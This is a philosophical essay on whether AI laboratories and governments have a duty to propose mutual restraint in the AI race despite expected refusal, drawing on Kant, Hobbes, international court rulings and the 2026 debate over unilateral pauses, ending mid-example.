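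Suppose a woman on a pier sees a swimmer in trouble. If he has already drowned, throwing him a rope would be pointless, and she has no duty to do it. If he is alive but proud, and has already waved away two ropes, most people would say that she should throw a third, because she may be wrong that he will refuse it and a throw takes little effort. They would not say this if the only rope left were holding a boat with three people in it. So a confident forecast of refusal does not settle what she should do, because that also depends on how likely he is to change his mind and what else the rope is needed for.

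The claim that agreement is the duty's only purpose is also open to doubt. A developer that adds to everyone's risk might owe the others an account of what would make it stop, whether or not they like the answer. A refused proposal may also have value for what it expresses or for changing what others expect. But to test the objection on its own terms, we can assume for now that agreement is the only purpose.

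### "Ought implies can"

The most familiar support for the objection is the principle that "ought" implies "can", which philosophers usually trace to Kant. It means that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. A man who cannot swim has no duty to swim out to a drowning child, though he may well have a duty to shout for help.

The shout is a problem for the objection because the principle concerns the act that somebody is supposed to have a duty to perform. Amodei cannot make Chinese laboratories accept a limit, so he has no duty to do so, but he can write to them and propose one. The principle therefore rules out a duty to reach an agreement but not a duty to propose one.

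The objector also has to claim that nobody has to take a step towards an end they cannot reach. In some cases this is obviously right. If a flood has carried away the only bridge to the hospital, nobody has a duty to drive a patient halfway there, because the trip cannot be completed. But if the driver merely expected the hospital to turn the patient away, most people would want him to drive there and ask.

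The principle is also a weaker excuse for people who caused their own inability. In Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's 1984 example, Adams promises at noon to meet Brown at six, then goes to a five o'clock film at a cinema 65 minutes from the meeting place. Once the film starts, Adams can no longer keep his promise, yet it sounds odd to say that he no longer ought to. Many philosophers reply that his duty to meet Brown did end, and that he did wrong by going to the cinema. On either account, Adams is at fault. A government whose conduct has made its rival unwilling to talk is in a similar position when it cites that unwillingness. If Sullivan is right about how Chinese officials see export controls, Washington is partly in that position, even if the controls are justified on other grounds.

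Kant himself is hard to cite in support of the objection, because he held that the worth of acting from duty does not depend on what the act achieves.

### Hobbes on seeking peace without much hope of it

Thomas Hobbes gives the objection better support, because he wrote about rivals who have good reason to fear each other. In *Leviathan* (1651) he asks how people should behave where no government can protect them or punish cheats. His first law of nature, in chapter 14, is that everyone ought to seek peace "as far as he has hope of obtaining it". Someone who cannot obtain it may use "all helps and advantages of war". On a plain reading, the duty to seek peace lasts only while there is hope of obtaining it, and the futility objection is the same claim about restraint.

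Hobbes's second law of nature is a rule of mutual restraint. A person should be willing, "when others are so too", to give up his freedom to do whatever he thinks his safety requires, and to keep only as much liberty against others as he would allow them against himself. If others will not do the same, he has no reason to go first, since he would "expose himself to prey". Hobbes would therefore agree with a developer that says it cannot slow down alone.

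But in chapter 15 Hobbes says that the laws of nature always bind *in foro interno*, in conscience, where a person must want them to take effect, and bind *in foro externo*, in outward conduct, only when it is safe to act on them. A man who kept every promise where nobody else did would ruin himself, and rules whose purpose is self-preservation cannot require that. The inward wish must still be sincere, because the laws require an "unfeigned and constant endeavour", though Hobbes says that whoever makes this endeavour has fulfilled them. He also says that a person who breaks the laws despite having enough assurance that others will keep them is seeking war.

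For Hobbes, then, the danger of performing first and being left exposed is what excuses someone from acting on the wish for peace. Disarming alone carries that danger, but offering to disarm if others do mostly doesn't. Another of the laws in chapter 15 gives safe conduct to people who mediate peace, because a law that commands peace as the end must also command intercession as the means. So a developer that wants the Hobbesian excuse for racing must have looked sincerely for a way out, even though Hobbes's first law looks like the futility objection. It is hard to see how a constant endeavour for peace could leave out asking for it.

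Hobbes still supports the objector in two ways. His first law exempts anyone who honestly has no hope. And where there is no common authority, each person judges for himself what his safety requires, so nobody else has the standing to overrule a developer that says it sees no hope. But people can hope for unlikely things, such as recovery from an illness that kills nineteen patients in twenty, and few of those who predict a Chinese refusal put the chance of acceptance at zero. The exemption is also narrower within the United States, where the companies share a government.

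### Futility as a habit of argument

The economist Albert Hirschman noticed how often people oppose reform in this way. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), he identified three recurring arguments in two centuries of opposition to the French Revolution, universal suffrage and the welfare state. The perversity thesis is that a reform worsens what it was supposed to improve, the jeopardy thesis is that it endangers some earlier achievement, and the futility thesis is that it changes nothing because something deeper fixes the outcome. Gaetano Mosca and Vilfredo Pareto, for instance, thought that extending the vote was futile because an elite rules every society, whatever its constitution.

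The argument that China will race whatever we do has the same form as Mosca and Pareto's, but an old and common argument can still be right about a particular case. In the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, most of the world's governments renounced war as an instrument of policy, and three years later Japan, which had signed it, invaded Manchuria. Anyone who had called the pact futile would have had a point. Hirschman did not claim that such arguments are always wrong, and he gave a chapter to their progressive counterparts. One is that history is on the progressives' side, so resistance is useless, and people who call superintelligence inevitable argue the same way.

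His work is more useful as a source of things to check. He complained that critics tend to declare a reform futile too soon, after a first failure and without considering that people might learn from it. That complaint has some merit here, because the American evidence about official Chinese attitudes rests heavily on a single meeting in Geneva in 2024.

Hirschman also pointed out that the futility and perversity arguments fit badly together, although people often use both. An action that makes no difference cannot make things worse. Someone who says that China will ignore an American offer, and also that the offer would hand China the lead, has probably switched from discussing an offer to discussing a halt. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, keeps its two objections separate. Its author thinks that an effective global pause is unlikely ever to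 happen, and that the machinery needed to enforce one would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny too much. If the claim about tyranny is right, nobody should propose such a pause, however likely rivals are to accept it.

### What a small chance of agreement is worth

Now suppose that an agreement would be good but is unlikely. Whether it is worth proposing depends on how much the proposal *raises* the chance of agreement, which is a different matter from how high the chance is. Take an invented example in which an agreement would cut the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, and a proposal would raise the chance of agreement by 0.5 points. The proposal then cuts the risk by

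0.005 × 0.02 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

A proposal that raises the chance of agreement from 1% to 1.5% is worth as much as one that raises it from 40% to 40.5%, because each adds half a percentage point. If the chance were 90% with or without the proposal, the proposal would be worth nothing, even though agreement was likely. So a proposal can be worth making even when agreement is very unlikely.

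Most of the evidence for the futility objection concerns how likely agreement is. Ferguson's "little sign" of an arms control agreement is an example, and so are most predictions that China will refuse. Evidence about how much a proposal would change that likelihood would include whether Chinese officials have changed their position after earlier offers, and whether they regard this particular proposer as honest. There isn't much of this evidence, and not all of it favours proposing. If Beijing takes any American initiative for a trap, a badly framed offer might lower the chance of agreement and so do harm. The second step of the objection should therefore say that the proposal will not *raise* the chance of agreement. That may be true of some proposals, but a general forecast of Chinese refusal does not establish it.

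Costs go into the same sum. Most people who worry about the race have a fallback, meaning a plan for reducing the risk if no agreement comes. Suppose the fallback would cut the risk of catastrophe by 1 point, and proposing has a 1% chance of wrecking it. The expected loss is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, which cancels the gain exactly. More generally, proposing reduces the risk if

*a* × *b* > *w* × *f*,

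where *a* is the rise in the chance of agreement, *b* is the cut in risk that an agreement would bring beyond what the fallback would achieve, *w* is the chance that proposing wrecks the fallback, and *f* is the cut in risk that the fallback would bring. (Strictly, the right-hand side should be a little smaller, since nobody needs the fallback if an agreement comes. When agreement is unlikely the correction hardly matters.) Each row of the table after the first two changes one figure in the second row.

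| Rise in chance of agreement (*a*) | Cut in risk from agreement (*b*) | Chance of wrecking the fallback (*w*) | Cut in risk from fallback (*f*) | Net cut in risk, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 2 points | 0 | 1 point | 1 |
| 0.5 points | 2 points | 1% | 1 point | 0 |
| 0.05 points | 2 points | 1% | 1 point | −0.9 |
| 0.5 points | 10 points | 1% | 1 point | 4 |
| 0.5 points | 2 points | 1% | 10 points | −9 |

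Nobody has measured any of these quantities. Still, the sum shows that agreement being very unlikely is not by itself a reason against proposing it, and that anyone who thinks proposing is harmless is making a claim about *w* that needs support.

### Very small probabilities

A sceptic may object to the method itself. If a 1 in 10,000 chance can create a duty, then presumably so can a 1 in a billion chance, provided the stakes are high enough, and people's duties will depend on who describes the largest catastrophe. Philosophers call this worry Pascal's mugging. In Nick Bostrom's 2009 version, an unarmed mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising him an astronomically large reward the next day. Pascal thinks the man is almost certainly lying, but the reward multiplied by its tiny probability is still worth more than what is in the wallet. Most people conclude that there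 is a mistake somewhere in this reasoning.

One remedy is to treat very small probabilities as zero. In the eighteenth century the French naturalist Buffon set the threshold at 1 in 10,000. According to his mortality tables, that was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the next day, and he observed that such men do not worry about it. The gain in the example is the same size, so a strict follower of Buffon might think it barely justifies an afternoon of an executive's time.

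But each of Buffon's men was considering only one death. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, about 8.3 billion people, cutting its probability by 1 in 10,000 would save 830,000 lives on average. Gong Ke recommended civil aviation as a model, and regulators in that industry expect designers to keep the chance of a catastrophic failure to around one in a billion per flight hour. People don't generally regard that standard as a case of Pascal's mugging.

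A cut-off also gives odd results when several parties could act. Suppose ten companies and governments could each reduce the risk by 1 in 10,000, and together could reduce it by nearly 1 in 1,000. If the cut-off were slightly above 1 in 10,000, each could ignore its own contribution, and they would all do nothing about a danger they would have to take seriously as a group.

The mugger also has no evidence for his promise, and he could as easily have promised the opposite. But hostile governments have signed arms agreements before, and the American and Chinese presidents did reach their understanding in Peru. A forecaster who put the effect of an offer at half a point might be wrong by a factor of ten, but would at least have past cases to base the estimate on.

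The sceptic is right that when the expected gain is this small, a downside nobody has noticed can easily outweigh it. The duty is most convincing where proposing restraint has almost no downside, because then nobody needs an exact figure for the gain. Someone who sees a faint light at sea should ring the coastguard even if it is probably nothing, but she would have to think harder if the call might divert the only lifeboat.

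### Alexander's case against stopping alone

In the autumn of 2026, several writers argued about whether campaigns for restraint divert effort from work that could do more good. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, began the argument on 31 October with *Against SURA* (2026), which simplifies a scheme from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, into two strategies. Plan A is to work for a global pause, which he hopes would last for decades. Plan C applies if that fails and the leading companies take alignment seriously, or are "alignment-pilled", as he puts it. These companies agree to pause for as long as their joint lead over the next competitor lasts, which might be six months or only two. They spend the time on alignment research, helped by AI systems that are nearly superintelligent, and release a superintelligence they hope is safe just before the others catch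 up. Alexander calls the plan dangerous, but he finds it hard to think of a better one if nobody can get a global pause in time.

Alexander argues against a position he calls SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". On this view, a company that takes the danger seriously must stop even if it expects the race to go on without it. Its employees should quit, including those who work on alignment, even if they think their company is better than its competitors. A country that takes the danger seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if other countries carry on. Alexander says that people who push for this are "burning our chances of executing Plan C" for a tiny increase in the chance of Plan A, or none. Plan C works better when the careful companies have a bigger lead and better alignment teams, and stopping work or losing staff would hurt both.

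All three demands concern stopping unilaterally. If a company offers to stop on the condition that its rivals stop too, and they refuse, it keeps its lead and its alignment team. Plan C even requires a proposal when two careful companies share the lead, because they have to agree on a pause and one of them has to suggest it.

Alexander's other writing supports this. In March, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* (2026) announced a protest outside AI companies' offices to ask them to commit to stopping AI research if every other AI company in the world did the same. He called this "a reasonable ask", but thought it so unlikely to happen that the protests would probably do more to raise awareness than serve as a coherent plan. He added that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had informally accepted something like it in principle, and that Anthropic had shown interest without making an explicit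 commitment. Alexander therefore thinks it is reasonable to ask for an agreement he considers very unlikely, while according to the futility objection nobody can sensibly hold both views.

Alexander was more explicit in a later reply to his critics, which Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. His first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. He rejects pressing the better side to "unilaterally surrender" after it has tried its hardest to strike a bargain and failed. He says he would not ask Ukraine to surrender, or ask any country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs, though he would welcome a treaty under which everybody disarmed.

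People often confuse proposing a mutual pause with pausing alone. Alexander satirizes this confusion in Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue in which one speaker proposes that America and China both slow the training of new models, and the other keeps replying that China would race ahead during the pause. The first speaker admits that there are serious worries, such as that China might refuse or might agree and then secretly cheat, and he would gladly discuss them if the other let him. Anyone who cites *Against SURA* as a case against proposing restraint makes the second speaker's mistake.

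A proposal could still damage Plan C through its terms. An American government that offered to relax its chip controls would be giving up part of the lead that Plan C depends on. Foreign inspectors might learn things that helped their own country's laboratories catch up. A company that campaigned loudly for a treaty might lose favour with a government that did not want one, and so fall behind less careful competitors. These harms depend on what the proposer offers and how. They would count against proposing in general only if every set of terms caused them, and proposing an incident hotline would cause almost none.

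### Irving on pauses with a way back

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, replied to Alexander's post three days later in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving 2026). He thinks Alexander attacked a caricature even of a unilateral pause. In the version Irving defends, a company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments too. It moves the affected staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. If others do not pause in response, the company resumes training. The company can define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a common definition. It can also say that it would like to adapt and strengthen the definition with other companies and countries later.

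Irving claims that Alexander's conclusions don't hold for pauses with this kind of fallback. He seems to be right about lasting damage, since the alignment team stays and the company can rejoin the race. But a failed trial still uses up part of the lead. A six-week delay like Anthropic's would take a little under a quarter of a six-month lead but more than two-thirds of a two-month one. The time isn't wasted if the staff spend it on alignment, though by Alexander's reasoning it is worth less now than it would be later, when stronger AI systems could help them. A company that only offers to pause, rather than pausing first to see who follows, doesn't lose any of its lead this way.

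Another of Irving's points does apply to offers. Irving argues that promising a conditional pause is not always easier for a company than pausing, even though the promise requires nothing of it until others act. To keep the promise, the company must use ambiguous evidence and some game theory to judge whether its rivals have stopped or would stop, and companies tend not to act on that sort of evidence. A company that pauses unconditionally does not have to make that judgement.

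Irving's worry is more a warning about how much conditional promises are worth than a reason not to make them. If the condition is vague, the company can always say that its rivals haven't quite met it. Proposers can address much of this worry by stating what would count as stopping, who would check and by what date.

At least one company already has a conditional rule, though it allows for less restraint rather than more. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. OpenAI evidently believes that it could recognise carelessness in a rival well enough to act on it. Restraint is harder to recognise, but a company whose rules let it do less when a rival does less cannot object to conditional commitments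 in principle.

### Mowshowitz and the value of the fallback

Zvi Mowshowitz, in thezvi, rejects much of Alexander's post but concedes more of its argument than his tone suggests. He agrees that actions meant to bring about Plan A can damage Plan C, though he thinks the particular actions Alexander has in mind often don't. He also agrees that Plan A will probably fail and that a large share of the hope lies in Plan C, which he calls Alexander's strongest point. And he accepts that SURA, fully carried out, would hurt Plan C.

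Alexander and Mowshowitz disagree about the effect of one more company or employee stopping and saying why. Mowshowitz finds it unclear whether this would help or hurt Plan C, though he expects reasonable forms of SURA to help it. They also disagree about the groundwork. Alexander lists public awareness, educated politicians and verification technology as helping Plan A, and companies that take alignment seriously as helping Plan C. Mowshowitz thinks all of them help both plans, to different degrees. This is plausible, at least for politicians, because one who has learned why a global pause might be necessary is better placed to understand why a company wants six months for alignment research before a release. If Mowshowitz is right, some proposals would strengthen the fallback, and the term *w* × *f* in the sum would become a gain.

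None of his claims about harm is a reason not to propose restraint. He thinks that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should presumably stop, and ideally should tell everybody else to stop too. He dismisses the defence that somebody else would build it anyway. On his view, duty requires much more than a conditional offer.

How far a proposer may endanger the fallback depends on how good the fallback is, and the participants disagree widely about that. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reprints, Alexander puts the overall chance of doom at 25% and says a really good version of Plan C would have a better than 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, calls it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months.

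Suppose, taking Alexander's figures roughly, that the risk of ruin is 10% with a really good Plan C and 25% if something wrecks it, and that an agreement would remove the risk altogether. Then *b* is 10 points and *f* is 15, and a proposal with a 1% chance of wrecking Plan C has to raise the chance of agreement by 1.5 points to break even. Somebody who expects Plan C to cut the risk by only 2 points, and an agreement to cut it by a further 40, needs a rise of just 0.05 points. The second person can reasonably make proposals that the first should avoid, though both want an agreement and both may think it equally unlikely. (Alexander gave his numbers in conversation, and his 25% is an average over many futures and not a forecast for a wrecked Plan C, so this is only an illustration.)

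In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, doubts that Plan C deserves so much protection, though he claims only medium confidence in his view. He argues that Plan C amounts in practice to the openly jingoistic case for racing, because in both the "good guys" build dangerous AI as fast as they can to be ahead of the bad guys. He also cites an old essay in which Alexander praised logical debate as an asymmetric weapon, one that works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for anybody. Buterin says Plan C fails that standard because any group that is sure of its own virtue could adopt it.

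Plan C requires the careful companies to widen their lead until they reach the brink of superintelligence, and until then their rivals will see only the growing lead. Alexander worries that pursuing an agreement will damage the fallback, but preparing the fallback may also make an agreement less likely. A company that weighs the first risk should also weigh the second.

Pace offers different comparisons from Alexander's. In one, Mexico's government discovers that drug cartels are arming to overthrow it, and that a group of citizens is arming to do so first, then arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it stops the cartels, should reward the citizens or arrest them too. Alexander chose cases of self-defence, such as Ukraine's, while Pace's citizens threaten the people they say they are protecting. Pace's comparison seems to fit a company that admits its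 product might kill everyone better than Alexander's does, while Alexander's seems to better fit one that could do nothing to slow its rivals.

The two men disagree about whether racing is excusable after bargaining has failed. Alexander excuses only those who have tried their hardest to strike a bargain, much as Hobbes allows the advantages of war only to those who cannot obtain peace. A company that has never offered its rivals definite terms cannot yet claim this excuse.

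## Duties to try and duties to succeed

Whether failed bargaining is an excuse depends on what counts as a real attempt. Lawyers distinguish obligations of conduct, which require a serious attempt, from obligations of result, which require achieving the outcome. A surgeon has a duty to try, which she meets by operating with proper care, even if the patient dies. A builder who promised a finished roof by June has a duty to succeed, which he has not met if the roof still leaks in July, however hard he worked.

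Suppose a woman promises her father that she will make peace with her brother. If her brother refuses, she has not done what she promised, but his refusal excuses her, because nobody can make peace alone. Now suppose she promised only to try, and never rang him because she was sure he would hang up. His stubbornness does not excuse her, because he has not yet refused anything and she could have rung him whatever he was going to say.

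An agreement on AI takes at least two parties, so a rival's refusal can excuse a company for not reaching one. But it cannot excuse the company for never asking, especially when the company has only predicted that the rival would refuse.

The duty to try can still be demanding. In its 2025 opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice said that neither kind of obligation is automatically more onerous than the other, and that obligations of conduct in environmental law require states to use "all the means at [their] disposal". It also said that some obligations have features of both kinds. Under the Paris Agreement, for instance, each country must actually produce and maintain a national plan for cutting emissions, and must then make a proper effort to carry it out. A duty to propose restraint on AI would probably work the same way. A company would have to actually send an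 offer with definite terms and then try to get it accepted, and only the second requirement would be a matter of degree.

### Kant on working for an unlikely peace

Immanuel Kant defended a duty to try at the end of the *Doctrine of Right*, the first part of his *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). The goal was perpetual peace, a legal order among states that would end war for good. Kant argues that when nobody can prove whether something is so, we may ask whether we have a practical reason to act on one assumption or the other. He thinks we have such a reason in the case of peace, because morality forbids states to settle disputes over their rights by war. He concludes that unless someone can prove peace impossible, we must work for it, and for the kind of constitution that seems most likely to bring it, even if nothing we know makes success at all probable.

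Kant adds that nobody has a duty to *believe* that peace will come, since there cannot be a duty to believe something. The duty he describes concerns only what people do, so they can fulfil it while still doubting that peace will come.

In a 1793 essay, Kant had defended a similar view against the philosopher Moses Mendelssohn, who thought that humanity as a whole never makes moral progress. Kant replied that past failure does not show that something will always fail, and so does not justify giving up even a technical project such as balloon flight, let alone a moral one. A Montgolfier balloon had carried two men over Paris in 1783.

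Hobbes limits the duty to seek peace to people who have some hope of achieving it, and he lets each person judge their own prospects. An executive who sincerely has no hope of an agreement is therefore exempt and does not have to justify her view to anyone. For Kant, she has a duty to work for an agreement until someone proves it impossible, and her lack of hope is not proof. The two philosophers disagree only about people who have given up completely, because Hobbes's duty still applies to anyone with even a faint hope.

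In Kant's argument, the lack of a proof of impossibility preserves a duty that already exists on other grounds, but it does not create one. This limit matters because his standard can otherwise look absurdly easy to meet. A town council cannot prove that the next town would never give it a swimming pool, but it has no duty to ask for one because it had no duty to obtain a pool in the first place. For AI, the grounds would be that a company adds to the danger, or that it belongs to a group whose members can avoid the danger only by acting together. Kant's argument will not persuade somebody who rejects both.

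He also leaves open which steps people should take. *Kant and the Birth of Modern Idealism*, from Classics of Strategy, points out that he expected peace to come slowly and gradually. His own proposals also became more modest. According to *Kant's theory of peace*, in the 1780s he wanted a strong federation that could coerce its members, but in the 1790s he argued for a league without coercive powers, while still calling the stronger federation the ideal. So a person can work for an ideal by proposing something less. Someone who thinks a long pause would be best could still offer rivals a short shared delay before new models help to build their successors.

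In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant allows states to postpone some of the steps he requires if haste would defeat their purpose, but not indefinitely. A government may likewise wait for a better moment to approach Beijing, provided it plans to do so at some particular point.

### Offering what one expects others to refuse

Another doubt is whether people can sincerely try to do something they expect to fail at. In many cases they can. Professional footballers score roughly three-quarters of their penalties, so a goalkeeper should expect the ball to go in, but when he dives he is clearly trying to save it.

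Some philosophers deny that anyone can intend an outcome they believe will not happen. A proposer can avoid this dispute because a sincere offer only requires her to intend to do her part if the other side accepts. She does not have to believe that it will. Suppose a farmer offers her neighbour a fair price for his field every spring, expecting him to refuse. Each offer is sincere if she would pay him if he accepted.

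Proposers who expect to be refused are tempted to be careless about what they promise. Suppose a company offers to limit its training runs if its rivals agree. Keeping to the limit would cost it $5 billion, and it thinks there is a 2% chance that they will accept. The expected cost is $100 million, and its finance department may well treat the offer as a $100 million commitment. But the company has promised to bear the whole $5 billion if they accept. If the board has never discussed that outcome, the chief executive may sincerely want to keep the promise without being in a position to make it. Kant's first rule for peace treaties, that they are void if a party secretly keeps back the means for a future war, deals with proposers who intend to break their word. Proposers who never expected to have to keep it are probably more common.

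Someone can make a sincere offer without seriously trying to reach an agreement. He could propose terms that he would honour but his rival was certain to hate, and put no effort into making them acceptable. This is like staring at the window in Lawford-Smith's example instead of throwing a brick at it. A serious proposer chooses the terms, the messenger and the moment to improve the chances of agreement.

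### What international judges expect of negotiators

International courts have had to decide what trying to reach an agreement involves, and their most ambitious statement concerns nuclear weapons. Article VI of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty commits every party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament. The International Court of Justice (1996) discussed this article in an advisory opinion for the UN General Assembly on whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons is ever lawful. The judges split seven to seven on the central part of that question, which the president decided with a casting vote. But they agreed unanimously that states must pursue talks on nuclear disarmament in good faith and bring them to a conclusion. In their view, Article VI goes beyond "a mere obligation of conduct" and requires states to negotiate in order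 "to achieve a precise result", nuclear disarmament.

On this reading, a nuclear power cannot comply just by attending talks. Yet no single state can conclude a negotiation among many. The most sensible interpretation is probably that the parties owe the result jointly and each must do its own part in good faith. That makes blame hard to assign, since every nuclear power can blame the others. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, brought cases against the nuclear-armed states. Three went forward, and in 2016 the court dismissed them without deciding whether anyone had broken the duty, because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the cases began. By contrast, anyone can check whether a single state has met a duty to try by looking at what that state did.

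In the North Sea Continental Shelf cases of 1969, the International Court of Justice said more about what a state has to do. West Germany disagreed with Denmark and the Netherlands about how to divide the seabed between them. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted every point on the boundary to be equally far from the nearest coasts, and believed the law required it. Germany's coast curves inwards, so this method would have left it with a small share. The court held that the law did not require the method and that the three countries had to negotiate with a view to agreeing. The talks had to be "meaningful" rather than a formality, and they would not be meaningful if either side "insists upon its own position without contemplating any modification of it".

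The countries had held talks in 1965 and 1966, but the court found that those had not met this standard. It expected new talks based on its judgment. It also quoted a 1931 opinion by its predecessor, which said that states with a duty to negotiate must pursue talks as far as possible but need not reach agreement. In January 1971 the three countries signed treaties dividing the seabed. The Danes and the Dutch had refused to change their position partly because they thought the law was on their side, and they negotiated differently once they learned that it wasn't.

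The case closest to the futility objection arose from the war between Georgia and Russia in August 2008. On 12 August Georgia sued Russia under the international convention against racial discrimination, alleging ethnic cleansing. The convention lets a state go to the court over a dispute that the parties have not settled by negotiation. Georgia argued that Russia's refusal to negotiate satisfied this condition. It had some evidence of a refusal, since Russia's foreign minister had said he did not think Russia would be in the mood even to speak to Georgia's president, let alone negotiate with him.

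The judges dismissed Georgia's case by ten votes to six. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 1 April 2011* (2011) says that negotiation requires at least "a genuine attempt" by one side to start discussions to resolve the dispute. Protests and accusations do not count. Futility or deadlock can satisfy the condition, but only after one side has made such an attempt. The minister's remarks had not ended the possibility of talks on racial discrimination, because Georgia had never specifically tried to hold any. The two governments had negotiated for years, but about the status of the breakaway regions and the use of force.

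Five of the judges, including the court's president, Hisashi Owada, wrote a joint dissent calling this formalistic and unrealistic. They thought nobody could seriously believe a settlement was in prospect or expect Georgia to make a formal offer in those circumstances. In their view, it was enough that Georgia had made its claims clear and Russia had categorically rejected them.

The dissenters seem right that it is strange to insist on an offer in the middle of a war. The majority had found that the legal dispute began only on 9 August, which left Georgia three days to make an offer. But even the dissenters' more forgiving test would not help an American official who predicts that China will refuse to limit AI. Nobody has publicly put definite terms to China, so China has not categorically rejected any. Under the majority's test, years of talks about chip exports would not count because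 they concern a different subject. A public essay describing a foreign government as a danger would not count either, because it is closer to a protest than to a negotiation.

Georgia's failure was not final either, since a party that has not tried can usually still try. After the ruling, the Georgian government said the court might have jurisdiction once formal negotiations had been exhausted, according to Civil.ge's *Georgia Says ICJ Ruling Leaves Room for Further Legal Actions Against Russia*.

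### How far the legal comparison goes

These cases show that a duty to seek an agreement, without a duty to reach one, makes sense and has some content. Judges have applied such duties, said when a state had fallen short, and refused to accept a prediction of failure as a substitute for trying. The cases are therefore evidence against the view that a duty to propose must be empty if rivals can refuse.

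These legal examples do not show that AI companies have such a duty. International law of this kind binds states, and the companies have signed nothing like Article VI. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them partly in return for a promise of disarmament talks, so they can complain if the talks never happen. AI companies never promised to negotiate, so nobody gave them anything in return for such a promise. The Georgian case is also about when a state may use a court, and that rule might be stricter or looser than a moral one.

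The legal cases apply more closely to governments. In the North Sea judgment, the International Court of Justice described the duty to negotiate as a special application of a principle that underlies all international relations and that the UN Charter recognises as a way to settle disputes peacefully. In its climate opinion, the court also treated cooperation to protect the environment as a duty under customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a particular treaty. No court has extended that reasoning to dangerous AI, though a lawyer might one day try.

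The comparison also fails because the Danes and the Dutch could learn from judges that they were wrong about the law. If a Chinese laboratory thinks that a proposed limit would unfairly freeze an American lead, neither side can ask a court to settle the disagreement. A proposer in AI therefore has to do more of the persuading itself. It also has to judge for itself when it has done enough, and it has an obvious interest in concluding early that it has.

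### Getting others to act on climate change

Philosophers who write about climate change have had to explain how people who signed no treaty could have duties concerning a collective effort that may never happen. In *Climate Change and the Moral Agent* (2013), Elizabeth Cripps considers what an individual should do while the group that could solve the problem is not acting. He could do what a fair collective scheme would require of him, such as cutting his own emissions, which she calls mimicking. He could also help the victims or reduce the harm directly, or promote collective action, such as by campaigning or organising. She argues that promoting collective action generally comes first, because one person's share of the cuts does little by itself.

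A company building dangerous AI has similar options. It could pause alone, as an agreement would require, spend more on alignment research, or propose an agreement. Cripps's reason for putting promotion first partly applies here, since a laboratory that pauses while its rivals race may not reduce the danger much. But one laboratory leaving the race would matter far more than one motorist giving up driving, because there are only a few leading laboratories. So Cripps's argument more clearly supports a duty to propose an agreement than it excuses a company from doing anything else.

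Simon Caney goes further in *Two Kinds of Climate Justice* (2014), separating first-order responsibilities, such as cutting emissions, from second-order responsibilities to see that other people meet theirs. Second-order responsibilities fall on anyone with the power to influence others by enforcing rules, offering incentives, or making compliance easier, whether or not they caused the problem. On this view, a government that controls the supply of advanced chips would have such a responsibility even if no company on its territory trained a frontier model. A laboratory that had developed a good way to check training runs might have to share it with a rival that wanted to comply but could not prove that it was.

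Caney's approach makes the duty more demanding and riskier, because pressure, such as the threat Goldstein and Salib favour, can backfire. Anyone responsible for getting others to act therefore has to judge whether pressure will work.

Pablo Gilabert, Lawford-Smith's co-author on feasibility, argues that when a goal is out of reach for now, people can have dynamic duties, meaning duties to change what they are able to do. If poor institutions prevent a country from protecting a right today, the answer may be to build better institutions rather than drop the right. Similarly, two governments that cannot yet check on each other have a reason to work on verification, even if they accept that an agreement is unattainable now.

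If every obstacle creates a duty to remove it, the duties never end. Gilabert and Cripps both accept that the burden on the person matters, and it has to matter here too. A small laboratory with a few weeks of cash left does not have to found an institute for arms control, but it could still answer a letter from a rival.

### A letter to three rivals

Suppose a laboratory called Alder writes to three rivals, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood. It offers to wait 60 days before using any much more capable new model to develop the next one, if all three do the same. Birch and Cedar do not reply, and Dogwood refuses. Has Alder done enough?

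Alder has not yet met its duty to try with Birch and Cedar. A letter can sit unread in a legal department for months. In Georgia's case, the International Court of Justice accepted that silence can show disagreement, but only where the situation calls for a response. Alder should therefore make sure that its request calls for one. It could write again to a named person with the authority to agree, ask for an answer by a set date, and send the letter through somebody that person trusts. If Birch still says nothing, Alder can fairly treat its silence as a refusal of those terms.

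Dogwood did answer, and Alder should ask why it said no. Dogwood may think that 60 days favours whoever is ahead, that Cedar would cheat, or that competition law forbids the arrangement. Alder could respond to any of these objections with a different offer or a joint approach to the regulator. Dogwood may instead reject any limit at all, which would end the matter for now. If Alder repeated its original terms whatever Dogwood said, it would not be negotiating by the North Sea standard.

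A single refusal also says less about Dogwood than one might think. Suppose Alder starts out thinking it equally likely that Dogwood is open to some limit and that it is firmly opposed to all of them. An open Dogwood would refuse the first offer 60% of the time, because the terms might not suit it, and a firmly opposed one would refuse 95% of the time. After the refusal, the chance that Dogwood is open is

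(0.5 × 0.60) ÷ (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.39.

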